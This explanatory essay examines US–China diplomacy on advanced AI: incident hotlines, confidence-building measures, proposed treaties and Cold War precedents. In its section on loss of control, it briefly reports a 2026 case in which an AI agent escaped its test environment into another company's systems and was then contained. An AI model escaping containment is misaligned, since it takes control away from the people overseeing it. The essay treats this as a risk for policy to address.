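# Near-term diplomacy and longer-term agreements on advanced AI among the great powers

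## What near-term steps and structural agreements are

Diplomacy on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) takes two broad forms. Rival governments can take modest practical steps, such as setting up a line to warn each other of serious accidents, or they can negotiate agreements that limit what each of them builds and does. They can agree on an alert line quickly. The United States proposed one to China on 20 September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), and within a week the two presidents agreed to create it. That was four months after they had agreed, in May, that their governments should talk about AI again.

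An alert line places no limits on AI, while a treaty could impose substantial ones. But a treaty would probably take years to negotiate, because each rival would have to accept checks at home and trust the checks done abroad. A government worried about AI therefore has to decide how to divide its effort between the two, and whether the alert line would help bring about a treaty or replace it.

### Steps that build confidence

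Diplomats call modest near-term steps confidence-building measures, a term from the Cold War. They lower the risk of misunderstandings or accidents between rivals without limiting what either side may build. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, defines them in the standard wording as "planned procedures to prevent hostilities, to avert escalation", to reduce tension and to build trust.

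The classic example of a near-term step is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, they had come close to nuclear war while relying on slow messages. An essay in Lawfare quotes the Soviet ambassador recalling how he handed telegrams to a runner and prayed that he would go straight to the Western Union office. The hotline gave the two leaders a direct link without reducing either side's missiles.

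For AI, the nearest equivalent is the incident channel of September 2026. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), written from Tsinghua University shortly before the two sides agreed on the channel, proposed starting even smaller, with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies that could later grow into a crisis line. A channel of any size needs supporting arrangements. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) lists shared definitions of an AI incident, routine exchange of information, a procedure for notifying the other side, and consultation afterwards. Without the definitions, an official on duty would not know which events to report to the other side.

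Most measures of this type involve either transparency (declarations, advance notice, visits) or cooperation (contact points, consultations, training). Puscas also describes rarer measures that involve restraint. The Vienna Document of 1999, a European agreement on military openness, restricted how often a state could hold exercises with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks, but not how many troops or tanks it could have.

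Some understandings on AI fall near the line between near-term steps and structural agreements. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement limits how AI is used, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who announced it, described no way to verify compliance.

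Confidence-building measures are usually voluntary, with no court or inspector to enforce them. But over time, the other parties come to expect compliance. Puscas notes that states have drawn stern political reactions when they suddenly abandoned a long-standing voluntary practice.

### Agreements that limit

A structural agreement is a lasting, usually binding arrangement that limits AI development or use and sets up means to check compliance. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a clear example from arms control. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors confirm it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a less complete example because it bans an entire type of weapon but has no inspectorate. Its members instead exchange declarations about their laboratories, disease outbreaks, past weapons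 programmes and vaccine plants. Those declarations are confidence-building measures, so one regime can include both kinds of instrument.

The United States and China have no structural agreement on AI, though drafts exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that works on the dangers of AI far more capable than people. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid the largest training runs, track AI chips and restrict some research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist, and that the agreement would sacrifice some benefits of better AI, end the American lead and risk leaking secrets through inspections.

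That last drawback largely explains why such agreements are slow. Verification, the methods by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, has to reveal enough to reassure a rival without revealing what the rival would like to steal. An agreement can hardly do without it. Scher and colleagues expect that if the two governments merely declared their chips to each other, each would assume the other was hiding some.

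Some opponents of binding limits distrust small diplomatic steps because they could lead to such limits, while some supporters worry that the steps will take the place of binding law. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talking to Beijing about crisis channels and shared concerns, none of which would constrain American developers. But it warns that talks can drift toward enforceable limits, noting that the Biological Weapons Convention and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the battle fleets of five powers, both began as talks. Puscas reports that in the United Nations discussions on autonomous weapons, a number of states insist that confidence-building measures must not become a substitute for binding law, while others regard them as a worthwhile goal in themselves. The UN Secretary-General's 2018 disarmament agenda took the middle position that such measures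 "can serve as a baseline" for legally binding ones. That is only a possibility, and how often it has happened is a historical question.

Track I talks are official talks between governments, while Track II talks are unofficial ones between experts whose governments may listen to them. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly and Beall, two former US security officials, describe a Track II example. They went to Shanghai and Beijing before the May 2026 summit to test ideas about keeping AI under control and to find out where common ground might lie.

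Such meetings matter more for AI than for most subjects because of what Xiao calls an "expertise-authority gap". Companies and universities hold much of the knowledge about frontier systems, but only governments can make policy or manage a crisis. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, also values the unofficial talks, but argues in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that nothing replaces direct contact between governments, even if that contact starts small.

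### Why the United States and China dominate

A great power usually means a state strong enough to shape international arrangements and to wreck those it opposes. In AI, that strength depends largely on a state's ability to build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and its control of the chips needed to train them.

AI capabilities have advanced considerably in 2026. In April, the American developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release it publicly (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). By August, developers were using AI to automate major parts of their own safety and oversight work, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

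In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), China's foreign ministry calls China and the United States the "two leading AI powers", and few in Washington would disagree. The gap between them looks narrower in models than in chips. Xiao describes the shock in Silicon Valley when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which showed how close Chinese models had come to the American frontier. On chips, Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own supply.

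Restraint by one country alone is unattractive because American and Chinese models are so close in capability. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are rough, and the six-month gap may have shrunk since. They still suggest that an agreement to limit frontier AI cannot work without both countries, and that the two could not sustain it for long without others.

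The same is true of some more modest measures. Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the example of physical security at biological laboratories, which every country that has them would need to improve. He expects that the United States and China will have to lay the foundation first.

### Four dangers and what can reach them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. Diplomacy between rivals can help with misuse and loss of control. It also has to address two dangers that rivalry creates: one state may mistake an AI accident for an attack, and competition may make everyone careless.

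Xiao describes how a government could mistake an accident for an attack and escalate. An AI system raises a false warning, misclassifies what it detects, or carries out a cyber operation that nobody ordered. Because the affected government has little time or information and already distrusts its rival, it treats the event as deliberate and retaliates. Suppose an American company were testing an AI agent that accidentally entered the network of a Chinese power utility. To Beijing, that would look like a deliberate American intrusion.

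Confidence-building measures suit this danger better than any other. A prompt message admitting the accident and explaining how to stop the agent could settle the matter if the recipient believes it, so routine contact beforehand matters as much as the communication line itself. Bessent said one purpose of the new official talks was to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A cap on the size of new models would do little to help officials interpret an intrusion when it happens, though rules on autonomous military systems might make such intrusions rarer.

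**Misuse by non-state groups.** Criminals or terrorists could use capable models for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. Neither government wants that, so they can cooperate without striking a bargain. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two delegations at the May 2026 summit were discussing a protocol of best practices to keep such groups away from the strongest models. MacCarthy and Schonander favour this sort of exchange, in which each side would share how it tests models and reduces their risks without making its own precautions depend on the other's.

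The difficulty is open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them. The Singapore Consensus warns that users can remove the safeguards relatively easily and that the release is irreversible, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes as "no undo button". Shared testing methods can help a developer decide whether to publish a model, but governments can't use a hotline to recall it afterward.

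A binding rule on model releases could, in principle, address this part of the problem. But almost all of China's models are open, and MacCarthy and Schonander think it would be a mistake for Washington to push for such a rule in safety talks, because Beijing would see it as an indirect way to hold back China's industry and the US government itself encourages open models.

**Loss of control** is the risk that a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot regain control of it. Xiao cites a small, recoverable case from 2026, in which an OpenAI agent escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The people responding contained it with the help of an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Governments can warn each other of such events, and Xiao would add a joint technical group that meets regularly to compare evaluation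 methods. These steps may help developers who want to be careful, but they don't oblige anyone to stop.

Whether that is good enough depends on how likely and how near one thinks the severe version is. Scher and colleagues believe developers are not on course to make superhuman systems safe, and that the only acceptable response is to prevent anyone from building them until that changes. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences put at least a 10 per cent chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

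MacCarthy and Schonander treat reliability and control as technical problems on which the two countries can exchange methods now, and perhaps agree on red lines once some trust has returned. This order is sensible if the severe version of these problems is remote, but if it is a few years off, the exchange could succeed without reducing the danger.

A developer or government that fears falling behind has a reason to cut its testing short, and its rival then has the same reason. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem, but the term covers two different situations. In the first, which game theorists call an assurance game, each government would gladly slow down if it were sure the other was doing so. Doubt is the only obstacle, so openness alone can solve much of the problem. In the second, a prisoner's dilemma, each government would keep going even if the other slowed, because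 it wants the lead for its own sake. Reassurance doesn't help in that case, and only an agreement that exposes and penalizes cheating can get both governments to slow down.

Public statements in 2026 point to the harder case, at least on the American side. Bessent said in a May interview that keeping the lead over China was "of utmost importance". In September Trump, who had just agreed to the alert system, said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Leaders say such things before negotiations, and their positions can change. But on this evidence, near-term steps address the race less than they address the other dangers.

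What governments can agree on quickly does not match what the larger dangers seem to require, and this raises three questions. In what order should the steps come, and what must be true before the next one starts? Which first steps are realistic as of December 2026, given relations between Washington and Beijing? Who besides these two governments has to take part for a given step to work?

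## 1962 to 1991: the order of steps between Washington and Moscow

People who want to start small on AI often point to the Cold War. In the usual account, Washington and Moscow first built trust through modest measures, and treaties limiting weapons followed. On the day the two governments signed the hotline agreement, President Kennedy (1963) called it a "limited but practical step forward" and hoped that "other more encompassing measures" would follow.

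The dates only partly fit this account. The table lists the main agreements by date of signature and gives the date negotiations on each began.

| Signed | Agreement | Talks began | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1963 | Hotline | December 1962 (US proposal) | Linked the two capitals directly |
| August 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | Banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground |
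| 25 May 1972 | Incidents at Sea Agreement | October 1971 | Set rules for warships and military aircraft meeting at sea |
| 26 May 1972 | SALT I | November 1969 | Capped missile launchers and missile defences |
| August 1975 | Helsinki Final Act | November 1972 | Introduced notice of large exercises in Europe |
| September 1986 | Stockholm Document | January 1984 | Made notice firmer and allowed inspections of exercises |
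| September 1987 | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | January 1987 | Set up permanently staffed offices to exchange notifications |
| December 1987 | INF Treaty | November 1981 | Eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |
| July 1991 | START I | June 1982 | Cut long-range nuclear forces |

The hotline, the sea rules and the risk reduction centers each took about eight months of talks or less. SALT I (from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) took two and a half years, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty six, and START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, nine. The Soviet Union broke off the INF and START talks in late 1983, when new American missiles began arriving in western Europe, and returned in March 1985. Having more parties also slowed talks. The Helsinki and Stockholm documents limited no weapons, but each needed the agreement of 35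 states and took slightly longer than SALT I.

The test ban treaty followed the hotline agreement by about six weeks, too soon for the hotline to have built the trust behind the treaty. Negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis pushed both governments towards the two agreements. Moscow had offered two or three inspections a year to check for secret underground tests, while Washington wanted at least seven. Leaving underground tests out of the treaty made agreement possible, because each side could detect other kinds of tests from outside its rival's territory.

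In the years before 1972, the order was closer to the reverse of the usual account. The United States proposed talks on naval incidents in March 1968, but the Soviet Union accepted only in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). By then the two sides had been negotiating limits on missiles for a year. Those negotiations also produced smaller measures along the way. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* describes two from September 1971, an agreement on nuclear accidents and another that added satellites to the hotline.

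The timing of the summit also helped. According to an essay for the U.S. Naval Institute, Herbert Okun, deputy head of the American team on naval incidents, thought a deal was certain once Nixon had accepted an invitation to Moscow, because "leaders want to sign agreements at summits". The two countries signed the naval incidents agreement and SALT I there a day apart.

One binding agreement even came before the hotline. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, the earliest entry in the Los Angeles Times' list of nuclear arms agreements, *The Washington Summit*, prohibited military bases and nuclear tests on the continent and let members inspect one another's stations. But neither side had weapons there to give up, so the treaty is little evidence of how hard it is to limit weapons that a government already values.

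The hotline also did not lead quickly to other measures of its kind. The strategist Thomas Schelling, one of the idea's main advocates, complained in 1984 that it "certainly did not initiate a proliferation of preparatory measures" for calming crises (quoted in Miller, *Nuclear Hotlines*, 2020). Governments mostly negotiated small measures and treaties side by side. The better evidence that small measures helped treaties comes from the Soviet Union, which agreed in 1986 to let foreign inspectors visit its military exercises and in 1987 to let them visit its missile bases.

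### What the hotline carried

The original hotline, which went into operation on 30 August 1963, was a teletype link that carried written messages. The agreement, reproduced in FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), required each government to keep its end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader. According to FAS's *Hotline*, the United States wanted to reserve the line for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for ordinary consultation.

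Washington first used the hotline to report Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. The first use in an international crisis came on 5 June 1967, when Israel destroyed much of Egypt's air force at the start of the Six-Day War. According to the Los Angeles Times (1985), the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, demanded to know whether the United States had taken part. President Johnson replied that it had not and that he was pressing for a ceasefire. The hotline's designers had something close to this exchange in mind, since a false belief about American involvement could have drawn the Soviet Union into the war.

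Five days later Kosygin used the same line to warn that the Soviet Union might take military action if Israel did not stop within hours, and that a clash could lead to "a grave catastrophe". Johnson responded by ordering the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The leaders exchanged about twenty messages during the war, and Miller concludes from them that a hotline can calm a crisis or inflame it, depending on what people send.

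Later presidents also used the hotline to apply pressure. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger helped draft a hotline message that he said was intended "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. Jimmy Carter said he sent his toughest message as president over the line after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Barack Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin against using hackers to disrupt the American election, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*.

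No complete list of the hotline's uses has ever been public, so nobody outside government can say how often it prevented a misunderstanding. The two governments had a reliable way to reach each other, but they still had to decide whether to use it and what to write, and they did not use it in the tense weeks before the 1967 war.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987 gave staff in Washington and Moscow regular business with each other, whereas the leaders' hotline carried messages mainly when something had already gone wrong. The staff watched events around the clock and exchanged information without involving the two leaders. The centers also came to carry the notifications that arms control treaties required.

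### Rules for ships and aircraft

American and Soviet forces met frequently at sea, often dangerously. They had about 250 hostile encounters between 1945 and 1972, according to a review in the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber flew several low passes near the aircraft carrier USS Essex, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone aboard.

Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, sets out the rules that Washington and Moscow adopted in 1972. Ships had to keep clear of each other and of formations. A ship watching the other navy had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Commanders could not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights onto their bridges, and pilots could not perform aerobatics over them. During the agreement's first year, the navies also developed special signals so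 that captains could show each other what they were about to do.

According to FAS, each side normally had to give three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger shipping or aircraft. Complaints went through the naval attachés in each capital, and delegations met every year to review them. At the first review, in 1973, they added a protocol that extended the ban on simulated attacks to cover merchant ships.

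Naval staffs had negotiated all this in two nine-day sessions, largely out of public view (Smith, *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*). They kept the annual reviews just as quiet. The American admiral who led the first review told his team to "take no interest whatsoever in any kinds of secrets" (Winkler 2016, *Trust Began with a Lie*). At one review, a Soviet admiral admitted that one of his pilots had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished, an admission he could hardly have made in public.

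The agreement is usually said to have cut incidents from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Pedrozo takes this figure from an article by a retired American admiral, and gives neither the underlying naval records nor a definition of an incident. Even if the count is right, the agreement may not have caused the whole fall, because it came during a general thaw in relations. Technology had also reduced dangerous encounters before. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) reports that incidents in the air fell sharply once satellites took over much of the reconnaissance done by aircraft.

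Particular cases are more convincing than the count. In October 1973, during the Arab–Israeli war, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean, and the two navies had no serious incident. Ten years later, after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet ships harassed American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the procedure in the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The American fleet commander recalled telling the Soviets, "If the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out," and said the harassment then stopped.

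The annual meeting survived poor relations too, though it came close to lapsing. In April 1980, a few months after the invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet forces of repeatedly violating the rules around one ship, the USS Harlan County. Winkler (2022) writes in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the head of the Navy considered postponing that year's review. A legal adviser objected that the Soviets could call a postponement a breach, and that the review was the place to raise violations. The Americans went to Moscow two weeks later but declined the usual lavish outings. Washington did delay the 1985 review by six months after a Soviet soldier killed an American officer in East Germany.

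Secretary of the Navy John Lehman said in 1983 that certain kinds of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised them at the annual meeting. In return, the Americans had changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. Neither navy gave up any ships under the agreement, which dealt with behaviour that both could see and had reasons to stop.

### Notice of exercises and the first inspections

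On land, one alliance might disguise preparations for an attack as an exercise, or mistake an exercise for an attack. The Helsinki Final Act addressed these risks by calling on states to notify the other signatories at least 21 days before manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. Compliance was voluntary, and each state could choose whether to invite observers.

The Stockholm Document set much stricter rules. States had to give 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks, invite observers to those with 17,000 troops or more, and publish calendars of the coming year's exercises. A state that doubted what another was doing could demand an inspection. The other state could not refuse unless it had already accepted three that year, and the inspectors could enter the country within 36 hours of the request.

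American officers used this right in August 1987 to inspect a Soviet exercise near Minsk. Four months later, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which allowed much more inspection. Inspectors checked the initial declarations of missiles, watched the missiles being destroyed and could return at short notice. Each country could also keep inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for up to thirteen years. By mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles. START I, signed that July, extended this kind of inspection to long-range forces, whereas SALT I had relied on satellites and other means of watching from outside.

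This sequence is the best evidence for the usual account. At Stockholm the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of its territory with no right of refusal, and soon afterwards it agreed to the same for nuclear missiles. The first step probably made the second easier to defend in Moscow. But Gorbachev had come to power in March 1985 and wanted to ease the arms race, which could explain both decisions. The INF negotiations had also begun in 1981, well before the Stockholm conference opened.

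The risk reduction centers helped more directly. When the INF Treaty required each side to notify the other about missiles and inspections, the two governments already had offices to handle the messages. A small measure can make a treaty easier to run even if it persuaded no one to sign. This is a reason to design an early AI channel so that it could later carry routine declarations, with or without a treaty.

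### The unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China borrowed much of the naval model. In January 1998 their defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up yearly consultations on safety at sea. The Americans avoided the phrase "incidents at sea" because of its Cold War associations. The two countries also agreed that year to create a hotline between their leaders. A memorandum in November 2014 added rules of behaviour for encounters between ships, including a ban on simulated attacks. An annex on encounters between aircraft followed ten months later.

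Shortly after nine in the morning on 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island. In an interview with The Wire China (2026), Joseph Prueher, then the American ambassador, recalls that the Chinese foreign ministry took no calls from his embassy until about nine that night. China held the 24 crew members for eleven days.

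Prueher thought the delay came from the way the Chinese government worked, since officials wanted a settled plan before they spoke to anyone. When he later suspected that the foreign ministry was not passing on his views accurately, he turned to two men close to President Jiang Zemin, both of whom he had met for tea before the crisis. He also credits his existing relationship with Jiang, though China had other reasons for restraint, including its pending entry to the World Trade Organization.

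The 1998 agreement was little help in those first hours because it set up a forum for consultation, not an emergency line. Several days later, the Pentagon suggested that the agreement might provide a basis for discussing the collision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001). The two sides held a special meeting under the agreement in Guam in September.

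In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that Washington believed was spying. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing declined, CNN (2023) reported. The Americans wanted to talk because relations were tense, but a Chinese defence spokesman cited that tension as the reason for refusing, saying that the shootdown had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for a call, according to The Washington Times (2023).

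Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which makes recommendations for an AI line, describes other failures of communication. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered in 1999, after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade, and again in 2001. When House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, China cancelled several military dialogues. Even when the line between the defence ministries is available, arranging a call requires 48 hours' notice. An AI agent spreading through a foreign network could do most of its damage in that time.

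Regular contact would help with delays like the one Prueher met in 2001. Officials who already know their counterparts, and have standing permission to pass on basic facts, could answer before their leaders settle on a position. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for this "habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing. Regular contact would help less when a leader refuses to talk in order to show displeasure. It may make refusing politically harder, as it did for the Americans who considered postponing the 1980 naval review, but the official on duty still cannot overrule the leader.

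Winkler's essay for the U.S. Naval Institute, from about the end of 2023, gives several reasons why the American–Soviet naval rules held up better than the American–Chinese ones. Washington and Beijing disagree about what foreign forces may do within 200 nautical miles of China's coast, so a flight that one considers routine looks like an intrusion to the other. Both governments also publicize bad behaviour, which makes a quiet admission of fault much less likely. Finally, the agreements with China are between defence ministries, while the 1972 accord was between governments. China's leaders have repeatedly ordered their defence ministry to break off contacts, usually over Taiwan.

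Winkler therefore proposed an agreement between the two governments. Pedrozo, a former Navy lawyer who had advised on the 1998 agreement, opposed copying the 1972 accord at all. He argued in 2012 that a similar agreement would give China's navy a status it had not earned and leave most of the problem unaddressed. Civilian agencies, sometimes helped by fishing boats and cargo vessels, carried out most of the interference with American ships between 2005 and 2009, and an agreement between navies would not have covered them.

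These differences did not end the talks. Military officials held the fourth meeting of their crisis communication working group in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, as Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026) reports. They discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Two weeks later the two militaries met in Shanghai under the 1998 agreement and reviewed the past year's compliance with the 2014 rules, as China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) describes.

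Godek and Elmgren are encouraged by the 1998 agreement's long life. They argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both governments find them useful. That is a reasonable lesson about keeping a forum going, but it is harder to tell from a year of successful meetings whether anyone would answer during the next crisis.

### Missiles and software

The obvious objection to using any of this history for AI is that missiles and software are so different. Missiles are large, satellites could count their silos, and governments owned all of them. Anyone with access to a trained AI model's files can copy them, and companies build most of the leading models. A cap on the number of models, like SALT I's cap on launchers, would mean very little. (Designers of AI limits have mostly looked to chips instead, which inspectors can at least count.)

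This is a strong objection to copying SALT I or the INF Treaty, but a weaker one to copying the hotline. In 1967, leaders could ask each other about an attack without first agreeing how many missiles either side had, and a captain could obey the rule against simulated attacks without knowing the size of the other fleet. Two governments could likewise tell each other about a dangerous AI incident without such an agreement or count.

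The reply does not cover the Helsinki and Stockholm measures, however, because they did depend on counting. A state had to give notice once an exercise passed a certain number of troops or tanks. The thresholds suited a period when, as SIPRI (2019) notes, huge armies faced each other across central Europe. Governments that wanted advance notice of large AI training runs would also need a threshold, probably in computing power, and some way to tell when a developer had crossed it.

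Even a simple incident line for AI would lack the shared knowledge of events that helped the navies. When a Soviet bomber flew low over an American destroyer, both crews knew what had happened and whose aircraft it was, so the annual review could go straight to why the pilot had done it and how to stop him doing it again. After an AI-driven cyberattack, the victim may not know which country the system came from, whether anyone ordered the attack, or even that AI was involved. A message admitting an accident would then be more valuable, but also harder to believe.

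Private ownership of AI makes the first message harder to send. The admirals at the naval reviews commanded the ships and aircraft they were discussing, so they could find out what had happened and order a change. A government official on an AI line might depend on a company to report that its system had escaped and to stop it. If the company waited a day to tell its own government, the warning would reach the other government a day late, even if the line worked in seconds.

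## 2018 to 2024: first proposals and first official talks on AI

The first proposals to adapt Cold War measures to AI mostly concerned armed forces. Because armed forces own and command the systems they use, governments could carry out these proposals without relying on companies for information. The US Defense Department's AI strategy of 2018 called for systems that were "resilient, robust, reliable, and secure", and scholars began to study what could go wrong between rival militaries that rushed to adopt AI. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that confidence-building measures could be one model for managing the risk. The same year Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, recommended such measures between China and the United States, citing the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as an example.

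The most detailed early list came from Horowitz and Scharre (2021), in *AI and International Stability*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They worried most about autonomous systems, such as drones that operate for a time without human direction. A drone may follow its programming in a situation its commander never foresaw, and if it has lost contact, nobody can recall it. The other side cannot tell whether anyone ordered its actions. Drones under human control had already caused trouble. China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in 2016, and Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in 2019.

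### Rules for autonomous weapons

Horowitz and Scharre's main proposal was an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 naval accord. Rival governments that joined would have to agree on how their autonomous ships and aircraft behave around foreign forces, and program them accordingly. One possible rule is that autonomous craft never fire first. Governments might also have to give notice before sending these craft into disputed areas and keep a military channel open for complaints.

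Such rules are easier to verify than most limits on software, because a rival can watch what a drone does but cannot inspect its code. The rules must also be practical for the people who have to follow them. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of submarines in the First World War, which could obey the old law on attacking merchant ships only by surfacing and exposing themselves to attack. Navies soon abandoned the law. Even when rules fail to prevent a clash, they can limit the damage. Indian and Chinese troops fought on their disputed border in 2020 but mostly kept to earlier agreements not to use firearms.

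They also suggested marking autonomous systems with paint, lights, flags or a radio signal. A government would then have to tell its rivals truthfully how independently each craft operates, even when it would rather leave them unsure. Both sides would need to understand the markings the same way, which is difficult because many systems switch between modes, and operators have sometimes misunderstood even their own systems. If a rival trusted a marking but misread it, that could be more dangerous than having no marking.

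Governments could also keep autonomous craft out of certain areas, such as a demilitarized zone, an airline route or contested waters. Each government would have to give up some freedom to patrol, and would still need to tell a rival's autonomous craft from its remotely piloted ones. The areas where a ban would help most are the hardest to agree on, because a government that keeps its craft out may appear to weaken its territorial claim.

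Horowitz and Scharre proposed an agreement that humans would make every decision to launch nuclear weapons. Governments would have to forgo any "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills the country's leaders. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automated one, called Perimeter. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledged that a state that fears losing its leaders in an attack may want a dead hand as a deterrent, and may be more tempted to strike first in a crisis without one. They also proposed a ban on nuclear-armed bombers and submarines without crews. As far as they knew, no state had deployed any, although Russia was reportedly developing an uncrewed undersea vehicle to carry a nuclear weapon.

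### Six measures for general-purpose models

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, attention moved to general-purpose models. Companies built most of these models, so the earlier proposals no longer covered all the important actors. OpenAI and a security research group at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes six measures from the workshop that either companies or governments could carry out. The table shows the government's part.

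| Measure | What a government would have to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Staff a line and agree with rivals which AI risks are serious enough to discuss on it | The other side may not answer |
| Incident sharing | Help define an incident, fund a trusted body to collect reports, and protect company secrets and users' privacy | Companies and governments may see little reason to report |
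| Transparency reports, model cards and system cards | Publish what a military system is for, its limits and its test results, and encourage companies to do the same | Outsiders cannot easily check the contents, and a rival may exaggerate or understate them |
| Content provenance and watermarks | Label AI-generated material in its own diplomatic and security work | People can remove some watermarks simply by compressing the image |
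| Joint red teaming and table-top exercises | Send officials and experts to probe models for dangerous abilities, or to rehearse a crisis | Rivals with little trust struggle to organize even a simulation |
| Sharing datasets and evaluations | Make clear what companies may lawfully exchange about dangerous requests that models should refuse | The data cover only dangers that testers already know about |

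A government could start labelling its own material without waiting for others. Labels would help if a fake video of its leader appeared during a crisis, as happened in March 2022, when a fabricated video showed Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. But some governments prefer tools that others cannot trace to them, and would have little interest in labels.

Incident sharing requires much more preparation. The workshop did not settle which events would count. They could include a model unexpectedly proving able to design a dangerous chemical, or a group using an ordinary model to spread disinformation, and these two probably need different procedures. Participants suggested copying the national teams that already coordinate responses to cyberattacks. The closest arrangement that the United States and China have agreed to is the incident channel of September 2026, three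 years after the workshop report.

Shoker and colleagues argue that rivals can cooperate on safety without helping each other build more powerful models, because safety research and performance research are largely separate. Horowitz and Scharre had earlier been more cautious about military AI, warning that an army that learned better testing methods from its rival could end up with more effective weapons. The risk depends on what the two sides share. A good method for testing a targeting system might improve a rival's weapons, but a list of questions that a chatbot should refuse to answer is unlikely to do so.

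Diplomats also cannot reassure a rival about models they know nothing about, so Shoker and colleagues wanted each country's officials to talk more often and more frankly with its own developers.

### Two declarations, November 2023

Governments began with broad statements of principle. In February 2023, at a conference in The Hague, the United States presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Steene and Jenks (2023) reproduce the final text with a commentary in a paper of the same name. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the declaration.

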